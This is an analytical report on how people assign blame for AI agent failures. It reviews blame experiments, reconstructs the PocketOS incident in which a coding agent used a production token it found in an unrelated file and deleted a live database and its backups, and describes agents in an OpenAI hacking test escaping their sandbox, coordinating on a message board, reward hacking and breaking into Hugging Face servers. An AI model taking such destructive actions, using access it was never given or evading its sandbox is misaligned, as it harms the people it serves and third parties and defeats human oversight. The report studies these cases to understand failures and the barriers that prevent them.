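Study 5 had no developer and split the AI into two parts. A language model interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" carried them out. Real agents work roughly this way, and the split adds no new person or fault. When the AI chose to hack, Brown's causality rating was 25.0, about half of the 50.9 he got when the AI was a single system. His blame rating fell from 49.7 to 28.2. When Brown had ordered the hack, splitting the AI made no significant difference.

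When the AI was split into a language model and a tool, the language model scored 68.7 for causality and the tool 78.4, compared with 79.5 for the undivided AI. The paper also reports this as a drop in the AI's own causality, but it counts only the language model's score. The tool scored almost the same as the undivided AI, so the system as a whole lost little causality, if any. People seem to spread responsibility over however many parts a story has, which shrinks the human's share even when the rating scales don't require it.

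If this carries over to real incidents, an account can protect the user from blame without emotional language. A technical report that lists the model, planner, tool and interface as separate contributors could make the person who gave the agent its access seem minor, even though such a report looks neutral and is often correct.

Both comparisons with Study 2 are between groups that Carro and Lagnado recruited separately, and the participants in Studies 4 and 5 were about eight years older on average than those in Study 2. The effect of naming the developer is also statistically fragile, with p-values of .040 for causality and .044 for blame, just under the usual threshold of .05. The evidence for an effect of splitting the AI is much stronger (p < .001).

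None of the five studies isolates the effect of wording on blame. They change what the AI did, such as whether it chose the crime or followed an order, and the wording changes too. The version in which the AI chooses to hack describes it as having taken "the initiative" and "decided, autonomously". That wording may suit a fictional AI whose reasoning the researchers made up. But someone writing about a real incident can change only the description, not the facts, and needs to know how the description alone affects blame.

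### Changing the description

An early experiment on who gets blamed concerned art. In 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait produced with a machine-learning algorithm, for $432,500, and publicised it as the work of an artificial intelligence. The Paris collective Obvious had selected, printed and marketed the picture, and it kept the money. It had apparently used lightly adapted code by a teenage programmer, Robbie Barrat.

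Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) based two studies on the case in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*. The studies had almost 600 participants, according to the Max Planck Society's *When artificial intelligence creates art*. In the second study, some people read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, and others read about an AI that was itself the artist. Those who read about an AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. The pattern was the same whether the picture sold at a prestigious auction or led to a fine for breaking copyright law. It also appeared when people divided $400,000 in payments or fines among the humans.

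The artist corresponds to the user of an AI agent, and the technologist roughly to its developer. So describing the AI as an agent shifted responsibility from the person who used it to the person who made it. The Max Planck Society's summary omits this shift, reporting that people who humanised AI wanted to credit the AI "and not the people involved in the creation process", whereas Epstein and colleagues stress that some of those people gained responsibility and others lost it.

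However, as in the bank-hacking studies, the AI in the "agent" version also behaved more independently. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the language or the behaviour produced the result.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, came closer to separating the two. One of Joo's scenarios resembles a real event at Stanford Medical Center in 2020, when only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians made the first list for COVID-19 vaccines. The hospital's leaders apologised and pointed to a "very complex algorithm". In one version of the scenario, a university has an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who has a dog and likes hiking and *Star Wars*, and "Tay determined the order" of vaccination. In the other, the university used an "AI-powered program" to determine the order. The AI does the same thing in both versions, but in the first it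 has a personality and is the subject of the verb.

The 163 participants rated each party's fault on a separate scale from 1 to 7. They rated Tay about two-thirds of a point higher than the nameless program, but they didn't blame anyone else significantly less. If anything, they blamed the programmers and the company slightly more too.

Joo's other two studies did find that the company benefited. In one, 180 people read about several AI failures and rated how much of a mind they saw in the AI on a seven-point scale. Each extra point went with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3.0 less for the company. In the other, 101 people read about a video company's AI that had shown violent clips to a small child. When the AI was described as "Tony", a fun-loving guitarist able to make intentional decisions, people gave it a larger share of the responsibility and the company a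 smaller one. The shares given to the programmer and the team that managed the AI did not fall significantly. The changes for the AI and the company were significant at the .05 level on a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction, but would not be on a standard two-sided test.

In both of these studies, people had to divide 100% of the responsibility, so any extra share for the AI had to reduce someone else's. That the company's share fell, rather than the programmer's, is still informative. Joo offers a different explanation for the conflicting results, suggesting that open scales may have made it harder for people to tell the parties' roles apart, and advises caution. In all three studies, the AI got less blame than the human parties.

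Which method is more realistic depends on the situation. Someone dividing a repair bill works with a fixed total, but an angry customer doesn't. At Stanford, some of the protesting doctors evidently blamed both the algorithm and people, chanting "Algorithm sucks" while holding signs that read "We don't trust them".

In the largest recent test, human-like wording had almost no effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 people in the United States read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the texts used human-like language and half used plain language. For example, one text called recommendation systems "smart engines" that make predictions, while its plain counterpart described algorithms that "companies use to make predictions". Before and after reading, people considered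 short scenarios in which an AI system caused harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible.

Hou and colleagues used a method that can provide evidence that an effect is absent, whereas the usual significance test can only fail to find one. When both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured wording having little or no effect on how any of the three parties was ranked. For language models alone, the results for the user and the AI were inconclusive.

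A further group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and came away with a much worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. But even these articles had little or no effect on how they ranked users and developers.

These results count against the idea that everyday talk of AI "thinking" and "deciding" gradually teaches people to excuse companies, at least over a single sitting. They are weaker evidence against the worry that human-like language in incident reports has this effect. The human-like language was in the general articles, and everyone then judged harm scenarios that did not depend on which article they had read. No one read, for example, that the restaurant's chatbot had panicked. Rankings can also miss shifts in blame, because someone who comes to think a company is 60% responsible instead of 90% will still rank it first.

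Joo found some evidence that a description of the AI involved in a failure can increase the blame placed on that AI, while Hou and colleagues found evidence that such language elsewhere doesn't change much. These findings are compatible, but neither supports the stronger claim that a company can reliably escape blame just by calling its software an agent. The November 2026 mock-juror study *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* also examines whether people who humanise AI blame it more.

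### Hiding behind a machine

People may also be blamed less just because a machine was involved, however it is described. Hohenstein and Jung tested this with students who used a messaging app to agree with a partner on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner was secretly working for the researchers. In half of the conversations the partner agreed with the student's choices, and in the other half kept disagreeing until time ran out. Some students used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, which suggested short AI-written replies they could send with one tap.

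When the conversation failed, students gave their partner 83.5% of the responsibility on WhatsApp and 64% on Allo. They took about the same share themselves in both cases, and the AI received the rest. When the conversation succeeded, they gave the AI no significant share. The partner in the failed conversations followed a script and never used the suggested replies, so students shifted blame from the partner to an AI that had no part in the stubbornness that caused the failure.

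The study is also small, with 24 students in each of the failed conditions. A few of them gave the AI a large share of the blame, and its average share is 7.5% when extreme answers are discarded. Again the answers had to add up to 100%, and only students who used Allo could choose the AI, so adding any third option might have reduced the partner's share. Letting students blame something else, such as the phone network, would have been a useful comparison.

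Feier, Gogoll and Uhl ran a 2019 experiment with real money, described in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021). In a German university laboratory, 149 people solved logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another participant's bonus. The substitute was another person in the room for about half of them, and for the rest it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people did. The participants whose bonuses were at stake could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, depending on what had happened.

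They were fairly generous even about failures, giving an average of €0.85 extra to someone who used their own answers and failed, and €1.30 to someone who delegated to the algorithm and failed. Delegating to another person made almost no difference (€0.73 against €0.83). In this experiment, then, delegating to an algorithm gave people some protection against blame when they failed and did not reduce their credit when they succeeded.

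The participants did not take advantage of this. About 56% delegated when they could use the algorithm and 46% when they could use a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their choice depended more on how badly they thought they had done on the puzzles. Feier and colleagues point out that companies might take advantage of it, and mention Lufthansa, which blamed its automated booking system for a rise in fares after a competitor went bankrupt in 2017. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

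The effect in the experiment was 44 cents, with a p-value of .041. Feier and colleagues tested the algorithm group and the human group separately, which doesn't show whether the advantage of delegating was larger with an algorithm than with a person. The people who delegated had also made a reasonable choice, since the algorithm was no worse than the alternative. They had not given it an administrator's password or ignored a warning, and people could well blame someone for that kind of recklessness even if they would forgive them for using a machine that fails.

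### When people look past the machine

An experiment from the same period suggests the opposite. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 American participants a story about a farm where "Jarvis" uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. In some versions Jarvis knew about the pollution. In some, dry weather made the pollution so severe that many people fell ill, and in others rain diluted it and nobody was hurt.

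When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They also blamed the robot less when it had caused harm than when it had avoided harm by luck, whereas people are normally blamed more when they cause harm. Stuart and Kneer call this reversal the inverse outcome effect.

Participants spared the robot, but not because they thought it had no mind. Overall, they were about as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as that the human or the company did. When they could choose a more cautious phrase, such as "had information", they did not prefer it for the robot. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that people are willing to blame a robot when nobody has been hurt, but look for a human who is really responsible when the harm is serious, as when people are ill.

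If that is right, blaming the agent should work least well for the most serious failures. But the study didn't ask how much blame the farm's owner or the robot's manufacturer deserved, so this explanation of where the missing blame went remains a guess. The effect was also modest. The drop in the robot's blame after harm was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant when it didn't (p = .078).

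When an AI behaves badly, some people blame humans as well as the machine. In interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants judged a range of situations in which an AI behaved badly, and in every one some also faulted the human dealing with it. One asked why the person would not "just walk away". Others, including some who knew little about AI, blamed the programmer. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how common these reactions are.

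Findings in the wider literature are just as mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite research in which people blamed self-driving vehicles more than the humans involved, and a 2025 study in which people assigned more responsibility to AI systems in everyday collaboration. They also cite 2025 work in healthcare in which people judged humans and AI about equally. The setting evidently matters a great deal, so a figure from a study of a fictional bank robbery is not a reliable guide to how people would assign blame for a deleted database.

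### From fictional cases to real incidents

All of these studies leave out the deployer who grants the agent's permissions, the person who matters most in many agent failures. Henry Brown had the same access as millions of other users, and the AI broke through the bank's defences without anyone having granted it access. Joo's team of AI managers comes closest to a deployer, since it made the final decision about which videos were safe for children, and humanising the AI did not significantly reduce the team's share of the blame. But the experiments don't cover an administrator who gives an agent far more access than its task needs.

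Participants also received the facts from a narrator they had no reason to doubt. Carro and Lagnado's stories begin with "Investigations confirmed" and then explain what the developer did wrong. After a real failure, the first account often comes from a company or a user with something to lose. It may be the only account for days, and readers don't know what it leaves out. An experiment that gives everyone the relevant facts can't measure how well people notice that one is missing, and blaming the agent may succeed mainly because they don't notice.

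A blame rating of 82 out of 100 also doesn't show what people would do about the failure. A customer might blame a product's maker severely and keep paying for the product. A manager might put most of the blame on the agent and still revoke its password that afternoon, which would help more than indignation. Apart from the small payments in Feier and colleagues' laboratory, the experiments measured only opinions. They also measured them once, among people with no connection to the incident, whereas people who follow a real case read several accounts and argue about them.

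A more useful experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could write four short reports of the Replit deletion, two explaining that the agent "panicked" and two only describing what it did. Only one report of each kind would mention that Replit had given the agent direct access to the live database. Readers would rate how much blame the agent, Lemkin, Replit and Anthropic deserve, using a separate scale for each, and then say what should change to prevent another deletion.

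If the word "panicked" does harm by itself, it should lower the blame on Replit even among readers who know about the database. If leaving out the database does the harm, mentioning it should raise the blame on Replit whichever verb the report uses. Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed a developer heavily once they learned what it had done, and Hou and colleagues found that wording alone had little effect. On that evidence, leaving out the database probably misleads readers more than the word "panicked" does.

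## Tracing permissions, product design and configuration after a failure

If missing facts mislead readers more than loaded verbs do, readers need a way to find the missing facts. A good case to practise on is the deletion on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. According to the OECD summary of the incident, an AI agent "mistakenly deleted" the company's production database and all its backups "after misinterpreting a routine task". The summary names PocketOS, the coding tool and the model, but omits both the credential that made the deletion possible and Railway, which hosted the database and erased it on request.

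A reader can find such gaps by working backwards from the harm:

1. Put the events in order, and note who vouches for each one.
2. Ask what made each step possible and who controlled that.
3. Find out what each of those parties knew, or could have known, beforehand.
4. Imagine one missing barrier in place, change nothing else, and ask whether the loss would still have happened.
5. Check the answers against what each party changed afterwards.

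The short record of action, credential, instruction and missing barrier was enough for Replit, but it covers only the first two steps. The other steps matter more for the PocketOS deletion because four companies were involved.

### The deletion in order

On that Friday, an agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers test changes before customers see them. The agent ran in Cursor, an AI code editor, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The main source for the incident is a long post on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* both report on the post in detail.

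The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that it was using a login the system didn't expect. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that PocketOS rented from Railway. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs sending commands to a service. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for what Crane, quoted in CX Today's *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds*, called "routine domain operations", meaning adding and removing web addresses.

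The agent then sent Railway one command, volumeDelete, with the ID of the volume that held the live database. Railway's server checked the token, found it valid and deleted the volume, all within nine seconds by Crane's account. This also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them with the volume. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion, yet the recovery took two days. A human mix-up caused much of that delay. Sarah Bedell of Railway told Chandler that a support engineer had thought someone else was already working on the ticket. Railway had restored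 the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Some later accounts omit the recovery. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such agents, describes the backups as unrecoverable because the same credentials gave access to both the live database and the backup store. PocketOS could no longer see the backups, but Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who haven't set up their own.

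The evidence for some of these steps is better than for others. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the command, the token and the immediate deletion. The report of a credential mismatch comes from PocketOS. The claim that the agent *guessed* the deletion would affect only staging comes from the agent's own reply to Crane, which he called a confession. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database*, warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis and so is not wholly reliable.

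It matters whether the agent really made that guess, because knowingly deleting a live volume is much worse than carelessly mistaking it for a test volume. Crane's post contains no planning text from before the command to show which happened.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what a company would have to prove to an insurer after such a loss. It distinguishes reconstructing the event from reconstructing the state of the system at the time, including the active instructions, the credentials within reach and any approvals. The public has a good reconstruction of the event at PocketOS but only fragments of the state. For example, the paper describes the agent as reportedly under instructions not to touch production, but the one rule that the agent quoted to Crane at any length is narrower. It forbids destructive *git* commands, such as overwriting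 a project's shared version history, unless the user asks for them. The deletion was a request to Railway's API, not a git command, and the agent extended the rule to cover it only afterwards, when Crane asked it to explain. PocketOS also had its own project rules, but Crane did not publish them in full.

### Could the token have been narrower?

Crane and Railway disagree most about the token. Crane complained that every Railway token in effect had "blanket permissions" across all environments, and demanded tokens that customers could restrict by operation, environment and resource.

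Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens already existed. PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest kind, which gives access to everything in a customer's account. A workspace token gives access to one team's shared area, and a project token gives access to a single environment within one project. Users could also use OAuth to grant an outside app particular permissions on a consent screen. But Abdelwahab concedes that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick", and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the job required.

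Posts on Railway's forum support that concession. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a customer called jjao explained to other users that leaving the workspace field blank produces an account-wide token, and called this "slightly unintuitive". In an older thread, a customer called pascal wanted a scoped token but could not get a project token to work, and a reply suggested an account token instead. Railway's *Use the Public API*, an older, undated help page, describes only team tokens and personal tokens, with personal tokens having access to all of a customer's resources.

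So Crane was wrong that nobody could restrict a token by environment. Railway's claim that "the right scope existed" is also doubtful. The token was for managing web addresses, presumably those of the live service. Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, lists no token limited to particular operations, and the narrowest one it lists for that job would cover the production environment. A token that could change production's web addresses might therefore also have been able to delete production's volume. If so, PocketOS needed a token that could only manage web addresses, which is one of the things Crane asked for and which Railway did not offer.

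Railway's people also differ on how the agent got the token. Bedell told Chandler that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" a token with full permissions, but didn't specify who granted it. Abdelwahab writes that the agent found the token on the user's machine, and Crane's account agrees. Since the agent found it, PocketOS is responsible for leaving the token where the agent could get it, which is less than if PocketOS had granted it and so decided to trust the agent with production. The word "rogue" also has more basis here than in the Replit case, because nobody had given this agent the credential for its task.

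Abdelwahab's claim that the agent "skipped past" Railway's safeguards is weaker. The agent used the same API that customers' deployment scripts had always used, and the API had no safeguard for it to skip.

### What Crane's account leaves out

Crane's post begins with his AI agent and its written confession, but most of it is about two vendors, Cursor and Railway, so he is not simply blaming the agent to protect his company. As Computing notes, he blames Railway more than Cursor. He uses the confession as evidence against Cursor, which promised "destructive guardrails" in its documentation. He reasons that if the agent can list the safety rules it broke, those rules were no protection.

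The conclusion is right, but it doesn't depend on the agent's confession. The deletion itself shows that the rules failed to prevent it. The confession adds drama and encourages readers to think the agent knew better, which nobody has established.

The account gives less detail about PocketOS. Crane comes closest to an admission in a sentence that CX Today quotes, where he writes that "we would never have stored it" had the company known the token could delete production volumes. Railway's admission about its token form makes this believable. Still, PocketOS kept a long-lived credential in a file that an agent could read, and even a credential that could only change web addresses could have done damage if misused.

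PocketOS's handling of its backups is harder to excuse. Railway's *Backups* lists the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", which Crane himself quotes and describes as buried. PocketOS evidently had a copy elsewhere, since a three-month-old one survived, but had not kept it up to date.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes PocketOS as using the agent against live infrastructure, while Crane says it was used in staging. Both descriptions are partly true, because the task was in staging but the machine contained a key that let the agent reach production.

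Another founder, Alexey Grigorev of DataTalks.Club, had a similar failure but blamed himself. Earlier in 2026, a Claude Code agent deleted the site's production database using Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within about a day. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had delegated commands that he should have reviewed himself. He then added more backups, daily tests of restoring them, and settings that block deletion, and Chandler points out that none of his changes concerned the agent.

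### The table of control

The table shows what the public record supports for each party. The last column lists the company's repairs, which often reveal which cause it found most convincing, though companies also repair what is cheapest to fix.

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew or could have known | What would have prevented the loss | What it changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
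| PocketOS (deployer) | The task, the files within the agent's reach, the token, its own backups | Railway's warning about backups; the token's reach was less obvious | No production credential within reach; a recent copy outside Railway | Crane's post announces no change to its own set-up |
| Cursor (product maker) | The tool's built-in rules and its default safeguards | Users had reported agents wiping databases | Holding the command until a human approved it | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement by late April |
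| Anthropic (developer) | The model's training | Its own tests had caught the model using credentials it came across | A model that stopped and asked | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement by late April |
| Railway (host) | The types of token, the effect of a delete command, where backups were stored | API deletions were immediate, while those in its dashboard waited 48 hours | The same delay on the API; a token for domains only | Added the delay to the API and to backups; promised a clearer choice of tokens |
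| The agent | The choice of fix, the search for a token, the command | It could have checked which environment the volume belonged to | Stopping at the credential mismatch | Nothing that it could change itself |

Railway ran the system in which the agent's mistake took effect, a role missing from the earlier list of developer, product maker, deployer and user. It did not build or deploy the agent, but whoever runs such a system decides whether a mistaken command can be undone.

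The case that Railway should have known is strong. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway employee told sungkhum that deletions through the dashboard had come with a grace period "for some time" before the incident. Bedell told Chandler that the delay also covered Railway's command-line tool, but not the older API route that the agent used. So Railway had already built protection against hasty deletions but had not applied it to this route. Also before the incident, a customer called tlonny had asked in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* how to keep backups safe if a volume was wiped. tlonny often wiped test volumes and was afraid of wiping the production volume by mistake.

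Cursor had a different kind of warning. In *Dropping my local db, even with instructions to avoid destructive operations*, a thread on its own forum, a user described an agent that reset a database and deleted merchant records it had been told to check. Another thread is titled *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB*. Both quote long apologies from the agent, much like the one Crane received. The threads show that written instructions had failed before, though not how often.

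Anthropic had publicly described the relevant behaviour in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing. The card included two cases from use by Anthropic's own staff. In one, the model needed to log in to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and without asking, it searched for and used a token that it knew belonged to another user. In the other, it lacked a tool for searching internal documents, so it used a token it had found for the chat service Slack to post a question from its user's account. Anthropic also reported that the model was less likely than earlier ones to take directly destructive actions. So Anthropic had evidence that the model would find and use stray credentials, and some reassurance about what it would do with them.

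Anthropic changed its own coding tool, Claude Code, to reduce this behaviour. PocketOS was using Cursor, another company's tool, so any equivalent change was up to that company. The card was public by February 2026, so both that company and PocketOS could have read it.

### Testing each barrier

The counterfactual test involves imagining one missing barrier in place and judging whether the outcome would have changed. The outcome has to be defined first, because the deletion both took the database offline and left PocketOS without three months of records for a weekend. Some barriers would have blocked the command, while others would only have made it easy to undo.

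A written instruction reaches the model as text, along with everything else it reads, and makes some actions more likely and others less so. Nothing checks the model's commands against it. A server's permission check works outside the model and allows or blocks the same commands however the model has interpreted its instructions. For this reason, Leung and colleagues do not count a written rule as a control boundary "if the AI system can still execute the prohibited action". A clearer rule might have saved the database, but nobody can tell without running the same task many times under both rules. Anthropic found that prompting reduced some of the model's excessive initiative in coding, though not when it operated programs through a graphical interface.

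Railway's server would have refused the command if the token had worked only for domains or only in staging, or if it had expired. Railway now tells developers of agents to choose "the narrowest token that does the job", and its OAuth access tokens last one hour, so a forgotten one would soon be useless. A workspace token that covered PocketOS's production project would still have allowed the command, and a project token for production might have allowed it too.

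Narrow permissions also protect less than people tend to expect. An agent that needs to delete records for its work can still delete the wrong ones. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave AI agents risky tasks on nine database systems, first with each system's default access and then with the minimum permissions its vendor recommends. Minimum permissions eliminated the loss of original data on two systems but made almost no difference on four others, including the widely used PostgreSQL and MySQL.

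Railway lets customers keep staging and production separate, but an account token works in both. PocketOS could have run the agent in a container, a sealed-off workspace holding only the files and credentials for staging. The agent would then have had no production token to find. This barrier clearly passes the test and was entirely within PocketOS's control. It also works when nobody knows how powerful a stray token is, which addresses Crane's complaint that Railway never told him.

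**Confirmation.** Crane objected that Railway's API never asked anyone to type DELETE. He recognized that an agent could type the confirmation itself, so he asked for a step that an agent cannot complete, such as approval by text message or email. That would have stopped the deletion if Crane had read the message before approving it. Cursor could have provided the same barrier earlier by holding the command until the user agreed to run it. A commenter at Tom's Hardware claimed that new programmers set their agents to confirm everything automatically, but Crane did not state in his post how PocketOS had configured this setting.

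A product maker can also filter out known destructive commands. Kaya and colleagues tested such a filter with scripted mistakes, and it matched or beat minimum permissions in eight of nine classes of mistake. But they wrote the filter alongside the list of mistakes, an advantage a real filter would lack. A filter designed for git commands would have missed a deletion sent in a web request.

**Delayed deletion.** The host takes a volume offline as soon as it receives a delete command, but keeps the data for a set time. The agent's command would still have taken PocketOS offline, but Crane noticed within minutes and could have restored the volume that afternoon. Unlike confirmation, a delay lets legitimate scripts keep deleting things without a human present, which may be why Railway chose it. Since the incident, Railway has delayed deletions through the API by 48 hours, as it already did for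 deletions in the dashboard.

The fix helps only if someone notices in time, and it apparently does not cover wiping a volume, which empties it without deleting it. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reports accidentally replacing a database volume that May. Support offered the 48-hour window only if the customer had deleted the old volume, not wiped it.

In May 2026, a Railway customer reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) that Railway's own assistant had suspected a volume was corrupted, erased it and created a new one. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded", so neither had taken effect. The assistant had proposed much the same remedy as the agent at PocketOS, but Railway's product holds its assistant's changes for the user to review.

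A backup is independent if whatever destroys the original cannot also destroy the copy. A nightly copy with another company, under a password the agent could not find, would have limited the loss to a day's records at most. Kaya and colleagues used scripts to run 22 typical mistakes on four database systems. The minimum backup each vendor recommends restored every tracked record that was lost.

After the incident, a Railway employee told document8n in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* that the company was separating backups from volumes. The employee advised customers to keep an off-site copy of anything important and warned that a copy inside the same project is not a real backup. In its current guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, Railway still warns that only off-site copies survive the deletion of a volume or project.

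Railway's disaster backups were out of the agent's reach, and without them PocketOS would have permanently lost the three months of records. They did not prevent the weekend's disruption, because PocketOS could not restore them without Railway's help.

### Why several parties could each have prevented the same loss

At least three barriers pass the test on their own: a sealed-off workspace, a delay on the API and a recent independent backup. PocketOS controlled the workspace and the backup, and Railway controlled the delay. The loss happened only because all of them were missing at once, so any one would have prevented it. When PocketOS points to the missing delay and Railway points to the token on PocketOS's machine, both are right. Neither point reduces the other, because responsibility is not a fixed total to divide between them.

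The arithmetic of layered barriers also explains why people get used to going without one. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Removing one raises that to one in a hundred, so the person who removed it will probably notice nothing for a long while. These odds don't apply when one event can disable several barriers. PocketOS had a database and recent backups of it, which looks like two layers, but both were on one volume and one command deleted them.

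The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose the agent could have found account tokens in two different files. Removing only one would not have prevented the failure, so under the test neither counts as a cause, although leaving tokens where the agent could find them plainly contributed. The broader test of causation that Porter and colleagues use avoids this mistake. In practice, it is enough to group similar items and ask what would have happened with *no* production token in reach.

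AI agents raise a more serious difficulty. The test assumes that nothing else changes, but an agent that meets a refusal may look for another way. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's credential in a database table and gave small AI models minimum permissions. The models read and used the credential in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused them something, though Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. These models are far weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, so the rates don't carry over, but Crane describes the same sequence of refusal, search and found credential.

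Barriers near the end of the chain therefore deserve more confidence than those near the beginning. Without one token, the agent might have just looked for another, whereas a delay or an independent backup works whatever route the agent took. Kaya and colleagues write that in each of the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents, "the data was saved by a layer the agent could not reach". Their experiments also give a reason to include the model in the explanation of a failure. With out-of-the-box access, the share of trials that ended in permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% depending on the model, about as wide a range as they found between database systems.

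Blame also depends on what each party knew, how burdensome the precaution would have been, and whether others could reasonably rely on that party to take it. By these criteria, the strongest criticism of Railway concerns the API. Railway had already built the delay, knew that one route lacked it, and closed the gap within days once a customer had publicly suffered harm. The strongest criticism of PocketOS concerns the backups, since the documentation contained the warning and keeping a copy elsewhere is routine for a company whose customers cannot work without its data. Storing the token was a lesser fault, because Railway's form made it hard to see what the token allowed.

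Anthropic's share of the responsibility depends on how far a developer can be expected to train such behaviour out of a model. Cursor's share depends on facts that are still missing. If Cursor ran the command without asking because that was its default, the product's design was part of the cause. If PocketOS had switched approvals off, that was one more decision by PocketOS. Cursor or PocketOS could settle the question by publishing the settings used that afternoon.

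## When the model's own behaviour is part of the cause

Anthropic's share of the blame for PocketOS depended on how far a developer can train a model not to use passwords it happens to find. An investigator who treats "went rogue" as only a figure of speech will focus on the token and the missing backup, and may never ask whether the model has a fault. Such a fault would affect every customer who uses the model, while a badly stored password endangers only one company.

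An AI agent can do serious damage only if its model tends to act harmfully, the agent has the opportunity, and nobody notices and stops it in time. The tendency comes mainly from training, which the developer controls. The opportunity comes from access, and detection is up to whoever runs the agent. An investigator can examine these factors by varying one at a time, which means putting a different model in the same position, giving the same model less access, or having somebody watch. Because harm requires all three, proof that a model has a bad tendency doesn't excuse the person who gave the agent too much access.

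### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a secret string. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Some got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

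OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR with Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Nearly all ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

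Ahmed's *'Going rogue'* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford on a "shell game" in which the designer, deployer, client and user can each say that nobody knows yet who is responsible. That wasn't possible here, because OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once. It had trained the models, set up the test and given the agents their tasks. If OpenAI wanted to shift the blame for its own decisions, the model was the obvious candidate.

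The models did tend to behave like this, and OpenAI traced part of that tendency to its own training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Models often learn to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. This kind of probing of off-limits systems became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the research model.

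OpenAI had also removed much of what normally restrains its models. In its first statement on the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it ran the test without the filters that stop its released models from attempting high-risk hacking, to measure the limit of the models' abilities. It later tested the effect of adding the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The tendency therefore depended heavily on the setting, which OpenAI had chosen.

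The difficulty of the tasks made things worse. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than customers' agents can, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find the board and join in.

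OpenAI had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble but was not running it on these evaluations, though staff did get other warnings. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a message board and reached the internet against the rules | An internal OpenAI team noticed both |
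| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal service during an ExploitGym run | OpenAI staff received an alert, traced it to the run and let the run continue |
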